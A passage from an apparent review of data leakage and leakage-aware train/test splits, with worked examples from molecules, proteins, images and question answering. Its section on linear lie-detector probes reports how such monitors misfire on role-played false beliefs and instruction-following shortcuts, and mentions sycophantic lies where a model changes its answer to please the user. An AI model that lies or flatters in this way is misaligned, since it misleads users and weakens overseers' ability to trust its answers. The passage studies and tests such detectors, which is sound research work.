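Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.9 without dataset A, 1.8 without B and 0.4 without C. The ratios are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, so its retention is the lowest of these, 0.2. Fomin flagged features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. This threshold flagged 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, a threshold of 0.3 would flag 14% of the features and 0.7 would flag 56%.

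Low retention means that much of a feature's weight depends on one dataset. The feature may reflect a formatting quirk, or a real sign of malicious intent that appears in only one dataset. Retention can also be low when two features carry nearly the same information, because leaving out a dataset can shift weight from one to the other without changing the predictions much. Fomin found that the flagged features separated malicious from benign prompts less well than the others, which is consistent with their being shortcuts but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

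Removing the flagged features made almost no difference. For Llama, the average AUC on mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. For Gemma, accuracy on held-out datasets rose by 0.7 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensated, and explicitly does not claim that the flagged features cause the gap between the two kinds of test. Retention is therefore useful for choosing features to inspect, but it doesn't yet explain what goes wrong on a new dataset.

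An audit reported in an appendix found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates, all of them benign prompts shared between wholly benign datasets. When one benign dataset is held out, the copies in the other benign datasets stay in training with the same label, so Fomin's claim that holding out whole datasets eliminates this leakage can't be right. Removing the copies could only make the held-out test harder, so Fomin is probably right that the gap would widen. The effect may be small, because accuracy on several of the benign datasets was already between 95% and 99.6%. The appendix gives no count of reworded prompts, which the malicious datasets could also share.

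Another of Fomin's experiments suggests that related datasets did affect the results. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of directly harmful requests and have similar activations. Average accuracy on the two was 71.1% with one dataset held out at a time and 44.6% with both held out together. Training on one apparently improved the probe's accuracy on the other. Whether this is leakage depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the probe works on kinds of request absent from training, it is leakage, and 44.6% is the relevant figure. The 71.1% figure is the right one for a claim about new collections of familiar requests.

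### Held-out datasets that share the shortcut

A held-out dataset can fail to expose a shortcut even if it shares no examples with the training data, because the shortcut may work there too. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this in question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a given text. They ranked popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset, along with some of their own, in two ways.

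One ranking used accuracy on five other datasets that researchers commonly use to test generalisation. The other used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase because it is close to words from the question. To measure reliance on each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut could solve and those that it couldn't, then calculated how much lower accuracy was on the second set. Questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for other reasons, but all the models answered the same questions, so this affects the ranking less than it affects the size of the drop.

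They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking of models by ordinary SQuAD accuracy had a τ of 0.70 with the ranking by shortcut reliance. Rankings based on two of the held-out datasets agreed with it much less, with a τ of 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Choosing the model with the best score on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more on average.

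To find out whether the datasets shared SQuAD's shortcuts, the researchers trained a new model on each and tested it on the divided SQuAD questions. When the shortcuts stopped working, accuracy fell by 3.2% for the model trained on SQuAD, 15.3% for the one trained on TriviaQA and 16.2% for the one trained on SearchQA. Training on TriviaQA or SearchQA evidently teaches the same shortcuts, and more strongly. A model that relies on them could do well on both SQuAD and SearchQA, which would look like generalisation.

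But shared shortcuts don't fully explain which datasets make poor tests. Models learn the shortcuts almost as strongly from TriviaQA as from SearchQA, yet the ranking of models on TriviaQA matched the shortcut ranking more closely than the ranking on SQuAD did. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual text formats in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also contribute. They compared few models and examined only shortcuts that earlier researchers had found.

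### Lie detectors tested across datasets

Researchers also train linear probes to tell from a language model's activations whether its answer is true, and often test them on a new topic. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. But the lies on all three topics came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

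von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. They asked factual questions under a neutral system prompt, which produced true answers, and under a prompt such as one telling the model to be a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, which produced false ones. In this test the system prompt alone reveals the label, so a probe can score well by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. The table shows the results for three of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, along with a further test explained below.

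| Probe | AUC with different prompts | AUC with the same prompt | AUC when true answers break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney, "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cundy, paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

Two of the probes fell below 0.5, so they tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones. Removing a useful clue would only have brought them down towards 0.5. They fell further because sharing the prompt also reversed other clues. Under the astronomer prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the instruction. The drop therefore can't be used to measure only how much the probes rely on the system prompt.

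To separate these clues, von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which truth conflicts with one clue at a time. In one set, the model has to do a sum and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that has learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions will therefore get them the wrong way round. Nearly all the earlier probes scored well below 0.5 on this set. The exception scored 0.956, but it gave reversed results in other tests.

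A model that passes a test for one shortcut may still rely on another. The Cundy probe's training data paired true and false answers to the same prompt, and the probe was hardly affected when the researchers removed the prompt as a clue. Yet it had the lowest score of all on the obedience test.

The researchers also trained a new probe on data that included cases where obeying an instruction meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.976 with shared prompts and 1.000 on all three special test sets. They note that the perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed the training data to break those particular links, and they expect other shortcuts to remain. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe was nearly perfect on the special test sets but scored only 0.171 with shared prompts, which none of the three clues can explain.

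Results can also depend on which layer the probe uses. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on, but those from layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly every negated statement. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. A researcher who tested only on more statements of the original kind would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

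A model's activations may contain a general signal of truth even when a probe fails to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement. Probes tested on the same kind of statement they were trained on had AUCs above 0.95, but probes trained on ordinary statements reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general signal exists and that training on one kind of statement had failed to find it.

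However, the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test. Its success shows that one linear rule can fit all of them, but the rule might work by adding signals specific to each kind. Finding out whether the probe detects lies in general would require testing it on a kind of lie absent from its training data.

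## Splits and reports that keep related data apart

A well-designed split can prevent much of the reliance on familiarity that the tests in the previous section are meant to detect. The basic rule is to keep each group of related examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, but forming the groups takes several decisions that affect what the score means.

### From the claim to the split

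Suppose researchers have chest X-rays from ten hospitals and want to show that a model detects pneumonia at hospitals absent from its training data. They can build the split in seven steps:

1. State the claim. Here it is that the model works on new patients at new hospitals.
2. List the relations that the claim forbids between training and test data. Two X-rays on opposite sides may not show the same patient, come from the same hospital or be copies of each other. They may show the same disease.
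3. Link every pair of examples that has a forbidden relation, using both records and a search of the images.
4. Form groups from the linked examples.
5. Assign each whole group to either training or test.
6. Set aside validation data, which the researchers use to choose the model's settings, by the same rules.
7. Search the finished split for forbidden relations between the training, validation and test sets, and remove any that remain.

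The list in step 2 has to cover what a model can exploit, which may not be what is easiest to measure. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* reports major leakage in common splits of protein complexes based on sequence similarity or metadata. Graber and colleagues give an example of two proteins with identical binding pockets but only 53% sequence identity, which suggests how this can happen.

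When each dataset is a domain, step 3 can show that some domains belong together. Lobandi and colleagues searched nine public collections of electronic-waste photographs and found that 49% of the unique images had a near-duplicate in another collection. Nearly all of these images were in three collections that are versions or re-uploads of one another. In a leave-one-domain-out test, those three should count as one domain.

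Researchers sometimes separate the test set carefully but then choose validation data at random. If one twin's scans are in training and the other's are in validation, settings that encourage memorisation may look best. A clean test set will then give an accurate score for a badly chosen model. Validation subjects should also have no relatives in the test set, because otherwise researchers tune the model partly to the test subjects.

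The last search matters because the first may have missed some related data. Korkmaz held out whole studies in the ovarian cancer data described earlier and still found thousands of suspected near-duplicates across the split.

### Three images in a chain

Two items can both resemble a third without resembling each other. Suppose two photographs count as related if their 64-bit perceptual hashes differ in at most 6 bits. If photograph A differs from B in 5 bits, and B differs from C in 5 other bits, then A and C differ in 10 bits and don't count as related.

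One way to form groups is to join all linked images, which puts all three together because B connects them. Another is to choose an ungrouped image as a centre and group it with every other ungrouped image within 6 bits, repeating until every image has a group. The result depends on which image comes first.

| Method | Groups | What can happen if C is in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Join all linked images | A, B and C together | No related image is in training |
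| Group around a centre, starting with B | A, B and C together | No related image is in training |
| Group around a centre, starting with A | A with B; C alone | B can be in training, 5 bits away from C |

Joining all linked images guarantees that no link crosses the split, but it treats A and C as related. Larson and Leach grouped their malware images this way and counted a test image as leaked if any image from its group was in training. This counts C as leaked even if only A is in training, so their leakage rates may be somewhat too high.

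The chains can also become very long. When Lobandi and colleagues joined all linked images in E-Waste-Bench, their dataset of data-centre hardware, 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds ended up in one group. They then grouped images around centres instead, with a limit of 6 bits, processing original photographs before altered copies and larger images before smaller ones. This gave 389,169 groups for 762,129 images. About 70% of the groups contain a single image, and the largest contains 943.

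The test set contains at most one image from each group, and every split excludes the 10,955 near-duplicates of test images. The leakage rate is 0 by construction, compared with 0.75 for a random split of the images.

The leakage rate of 0 covers only images in the same group. An image 6 bits from a group's centre joins that group and an image 7 bits away does not, even though the two images may differ by a single bit. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the leakage rate is still 0. A final search for training images within 6 bits of each test image would find such pairs.

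Lobandi and colleagues used this split in the experiment described earlier, where leakage raised scores by 3.0 points on model-made test labels but by almost nothing on human labels. Any near-duplicates that the grouping missed were in both training sets, so the experiment could not measure their effect.

They also removed training images that came from the same web page as a test image, a relation that the hashes don't cover. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but they consider differences of less than about one point between single training runs too small to interpret.

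Chemists have the same problem at the edges of groups. Butina clustering, a common method, groups molecules around centres. *On the limitations of molecular representations* (2026) applied it to about 20,000 molecules and found very similar ones in different clusters, even at a widely used cautious threshold. This may be partly because the paper clustered the molecules by their fingerprints, which list small substructures, but judged the results by a different measure of structural similarity.

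### When one group holds most of the data

Groups can also merge when researchers forbid several relations at once. In a collection of repair guides, for example, identical steps might count as related, and so might all the steps of one guide. If two guides both contain the step "switch off the power", all their steps then fall into one group. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) points out that chains of relations like this can connect steps that neither relation links on its own. If the shared step is common enough, most of the collection becomes one group.

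*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) evaluates an AI agent that converts Oracle databases to PostgreSQL. Grouping the paper's 1,833 examples by both PostgreSQL target and documentation family put 96% of them in one group. Grouping by target alone gave 664 groups, the largest with 51 examples. The researchers shuffled these 664 groups and assigned each one to whichever of the three sets was furthest below its intended size.

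In the original split, 72% of the test examples shared a target with a training example. In the new split none do, and an automatic test checks every pair of sets for shared targets. But 88 of the 113 documentation families in the new test set (78%) also appear in training, compared with 109 of 136 (80%) before, so the new score can support a claim about new targets but not about new topics.

Researchers who need to forbid both relations can delete some examples instead. *Refnd* (2026) divides an oversized group into communities with many links inside them and few between them. It assigns each community to training or test, then deletes any training example still linked to a test example, so no forbidden relation remains between the two sets. With C in the test set, this deletes B and keeps A. The loss is usually much smaller than if the whole chain had to stay together. This seems the best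 default when joining all linked examples makes too large a group.

Counting fewer pairs as related also breaks up large groups, but it makes the test easier. *Critical Mass* (2026) tried to split a large public library of molecules so that no two molecules within a structural distance of 10 were in different sets. One group was too big to allow a split into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data. A limit of 5 allowed this split, but the held-out molecules were closer to the training data. Pairs at a distance of 5 to 10, which may differ by a single ring substitution, could now be in different sets.

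The stricter limit would also have made a test set drawn from outside the giant group unrepresentative, because the median masses of molecules inside and outside the group differed by 122 daltons. With the looser limit, the difference between the training and held-out molecules was only 12 daltons.

### Splitting as an optimisation problem

All these methods need a yes-or-no decision about whether two examples are related. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, treat similarity as a matter of degree and look for the split with the least total similarity across it. They define the leakage of a split π as

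L(π) = Σ sim(x, x′) × κ(x) × κ(x′).

The sum covers every pair of clusters that the split puts in different sets. Here, sim is the similarity of two clusters, and κ is the number of examples in a cluster. For example, separating a cluster of 30 molecules from a cluster of 20 with a similarity of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 30 × 20 = 240 to the sum.

Putting all the data in one set would reduce L to zero, so DataSAIL requires each set to be close to its intended size. It can also require each set to contain roughly its share of every class. Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. DataSAIL therefore groups the data into a fixed number of clusters and divides those between the sets, which is a much smaller problem. On one toxicity dataset, about 50 clusters gave a good split, and using more than 150 brought no improvement.

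Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, compared DataSAIL with the recommended splits of 14 molecular datasets. DataSAIL's splits had less leakage on all 14, but the size of the reduction varied widely. A scaled version of L fell from 0.32 to 0.14 on one dataset and only from 0.33 to 0.31 on another. A random 80/10/10 split separates 34% of all pairs, so a "leakage-reduced" split that scores 0.31 is not much better than chance.

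Because L adds up all similarity, many weak similarities can outweigh an exact copy. One copy across the split adds 1, while a hundred pairs with a similarity of 0.05 add 5. The clustering usually keeps copies together but doesn't guarantee it. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how similar any one pair across the split can be. For example, no training protein in its split has more than 50% sequence identity with a protein in the validation or test set.

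By the scaled score, their split leaks slightly more than DataSAIL's best one, at 0.448 against 0.428. But DataSAIL was designed to minimise this score, so the comparison favours it. Even so, on PINDER, a dataset of protein pairs, the published split leaked less than DataSAIL's, at 0.007 against 0.014. If near-copies are the main worry, a limit on the largest similarity gives a more useful guarantee. Researchers can check both the scaled score and the largest similarity.

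### Pairs with one familiar member

Some models take two inputs, such as two proteins that may interact. A test pair can be new even if the model trained on both proteins in other pairs. In 2012, Park and Marcotte divided test pairs into those with both proteins in the training data (C1), those with only one (C2) and those with neither (C3).

Ordinary cross-validation tests almost only C1 pairs. According to *SPRINT*, a paper on predicting human protein interactions, C1 pairs made up only 19.2% of the human pairs in a large database, while C2 made up 49.2% and C3 31.6%. A cross-validation score therefore applied to less than a fifth of the pairs in that database. On yeast data, the method in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* had an AUC of 0.82 on C1 pairs, 0.62 on C2 pairs and 0.61 on C3 pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5,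 so the method lost most of its advantage over guessing when even one protein in a pair was missing from the training set.

*An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* built the three tests by dividing yeast proteins into part A, with 2,230 proteins, and part B, with the remaining 300. It used four fifths of the pairs within A for training and the other fifth for the C1 test. The C2 test used pairs with one protein from each part, and the C3 test used pairs within B. C3 is the hardest test, and it is also the smallest because only 1.4% of all possible pairs lie within B.

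A C3 pair can still contain a close relative of a training protein, because the classes depend only on whether the same protein appears in the training set. DataSAIL can separate similar proteins as well as identical ones, for both members of a pair. When Joeres and colleagues used it this way to split data on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, every model did substantially worse than on any other split they tested.

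DataSAIL discards a drug–protein pair if one is on the training side of the split and the other is on the test side. Suppose 80% of the drugs and 80% of the proteins are on the training side, and the pairs are spread evenly. Then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs are available for training, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% are available for testing, and the other 32% are discarded. Each discarded pair has only one member on the training side, so it could be used for a C2 test. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* describes how to score each kind of pair separately.

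### Filtering the training data around a fixed test

Re-dividing a dataset makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Graber and colleagues avoided this in CleanSplit, their filtered version of the PDBbind training data, by leaving the established test complexes alone. They deleted a training complex if it met three conditions in comparison with any test complex:

- The proteins had a structural similarity above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
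- The similarity of the ligands, plus 1 minus the distance between their positions in the protein, was above 0.8.
- The binding strengths differed by no more than a factor of ten.

For example, two ligands with a similarity of 0.6 meet the second condition if their distance is 0.3, because 0.6 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.3, but not if their distance is 0.9, because 0.6 + (1 − 0.9) = 0.7. Graber and colleagues also deleted training complexes that had nearly the same ligand as a test complex and a similar binding strength, regardless of the protein. Together, these rules removed 711 of 18,623 training complexes.

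The filter removed another 1,451 complexes to reduce repetition within the training data. It repeatedly deleted the complex with the most close relatives until none had any left, which makes it much safer to choose validation data at random. Although this left less training data, it consistently improved performance on the test complexes.

In the previous section's comparison, the error of GEMS rose from 1.22 to 1.31 after filtering. Graber and colleagues also trained GEMS without any information about the protein, which should make it impossible to learn how the two molecules interact. This version's error was 1.42 with the full training data and 1.57 with CleanSplit.

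They take the second figure as evidence that a model has to learn about interactions to do well once the leak is gone. The change is modest, though. Leaving out the protein raised the error by about 0.20 with the full data and by 0.26 with CleanSplit.

### Several test domains for one model

Even a clean split gives little evidence about other domains if it holds out only one. A leave-one-domain-out test trains a separate model for each held-out domain, so each model is tested on only one new domain, whereas a model in use may face many. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends testing each trained model on several. Its dataset has more than 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object, in ten shared settings such as grass, water and dim light. The standard test uses six settings in three runs, each training on four and testing on the other two, so that each setting is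 held out once.

The table shows accuracy for ordinary training, EoA (the method with the best average) and a model trained partly on other images from the test settings.

| Training | Autumn | Rock | Dim | Grass | Outdoor | Water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.9% | 79.8% | 72.4% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| EoA | 82.9% | 81.9% | 75.8% | 83.3% | 78.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
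| Test settings included | 91.2% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 86.2% | 89.3% |

The choice of setting affects accuracy far more than the choice of method. With ordinary training, accuracy is 11 points higher on grass than on water, while EoA improves the average by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the standard deviation across domains. They argue that the standard deviation means little in a leave-one-domain-out test, where each score comes from a different model. Their own figures have a milder form of this problem, because the scores for six settings come from three models.

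Adding test domains helps only if they are independent of the training domains. Most photographs taken on grass are also outdoors, so a model trained on the grass images has already seen many outdoor scenes. The images also come from web searches, and different search phrases can return the same photograph. A benchmark with many domains therefore still needs to be checked for related data.

### Scores by distance from the training data

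Two models can have the same average accuracy even if one gets worse faster on unfamiliar data. To show the difference, researchers can measure each test example's similarity to its nearest training example, as *Critical Mass* does for molecules, and report accuracy separately for near and distant examples.

| Test examples | Share of test set | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to training data | 40% | 90% | 78% |
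| Intermediate | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Distant | 20% | 45% | 69% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 75% |

A hospital that expects 10% close, 30% intermediate and 60% distant cases can calculate how accurate each model would be on that mix. Model 1 would be right on 0.1 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.6 × 45 = 58.5% of cases, and Model 2 on 71.7%. The researchers don't have to guess the hospital's mix in advance. Having to make such a guess was the main difficulty for the use-based view and in the dispute over maps.

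Distant examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as their mix of classes. Lobandi and colleagues accounted for this when they grouped their test images by the number of training images from the same website. For each group, they calculated the accuracy expected from its mix of classes. Accuracy was 60.3% on sites with fewer than 100 training images, compared with an expected 60.7%, and 62.0% on sites with 10,000 or more, compared with an expected 66.1%. Having more training images from a site therefore doesn't seem to have helped.

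The test by Lobandi and colleagues doesn't show that the model works on new sites, because only 4 of the 9,761 test images came from a site with no images in training. They say themselves that the test can't measure generalisation to unseen sources.

### What separation costs

The most serious drawback is that a dataset with many examples may have few independent groups. The 60.3% above comes from 355 images, taken from only 22 websites. When Lobandi and colleagues resampled whole websites, the 95% interval was 40.0% to 73.3%. If the images were independent, it would extend only about five points either side of 60.3%. In NICO++, if the six settings were a random sample of all settings, the interval for ordinary training would be about 72% to 82%, however many photographs each setting contained.

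This uncertainty comes from having data from only 22 websites, not from how the data are split, so the narrower interval is wrong for a claim about new websites. Comparisons between methods can also be much more precise than the scores themselves, because both methods are tested on the same domains. EoA beat ordinary training in all six settings, by 1.0 to 3.4 points, and the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.8 points for the average gain.

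Separation also leaves less data for training. Removing test-related data from CleanSplit took out under 4%, but the loss was about a third in the drug–protein example. Researchers can use the size-matched comparison from the previous section to check whether having less training data lowered the score. After the evaluation, they can train the final model on everything, including the test data. The published score then comes from a model trained on less data, so it is probably slightly too low for the final model.

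Keeping similar examples together can upset the balance of classes if those examples tend to have the same label. Joeres and colleagues warn that in such cases DataSAIL will produce very unbalanced sets unless the user tells it to preserve the class proportions. With that constraint, it still reduced leakage on a toxicity dataset with classes of 6,889 and 942 molecules. If every example of a rare class belongs to one group, no splitting method can test whether a model recognises that class in unrelated examples, and a random split would hide this limitation.

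Finally, a test may be harder than real use. Joeres and colleagues say that DataSAIL's splits give overly pessimistic results when future data will resemble the training data. Some other methods deliberately make the training and test sets as different as possible. *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* points out that this is not the same as minimising leakage. A test only has to exclude the relations between training and test data that the claim being tested rules out. When readers will have different uses in mind, scores reported by distance from the training data are more informative than a single score from a strict split.

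### What to report

Researchers should report which relations their split excludes and how well they looked for them. The table shows what such a report could look like for the invented study of emotions described earlier, which has eight pairs of twins and four people without relatives in the study.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model works on people unrelated to anyone in its training data |
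| Forbidden relations | Same person, same family |
| Search | Questions to participants about relatives; a comparison of all scans for copies |
| Groups | 20 people in 12 families, none with more than two members in the study |
| Leakage rate | 0.80 with one person held out at a time; no known relatives with whole families held out |
| Score for the claim | 60%, with an interval based on 12 families |
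| Score on the ordinary split | 84% |
| Data removed | None |
| Relations that remain | Everyone used the same scanner |

Giving both scores shows how much the result depends on familiar data and lets readers compare it with older work. *GRIPHIN*, a 2026 paper on predicting binding strength, similarly reports results on the original PDBbind test, on CleanSplit and on the split by Li and colleagues. A study with several test domains should give the score and the number of independent groups for each one.

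The report should also distinguish relations that the researchers ruled out from those they couldn't check. In their audit of time-series datasets, Swelam and colleagues marked each split as leaking, clean or unknown, and used "unknown" when the documentation didn't make clear whether the two sides shared a person, device or session.

Where privacy allows, researchers should publish each example's group, the split and the model's prediction for each test example. If someone later discovers that a participant in the test set is a cousin of one in the training set, researchers can leave out the test participant's predictions and recalculate the score without retraining the model.
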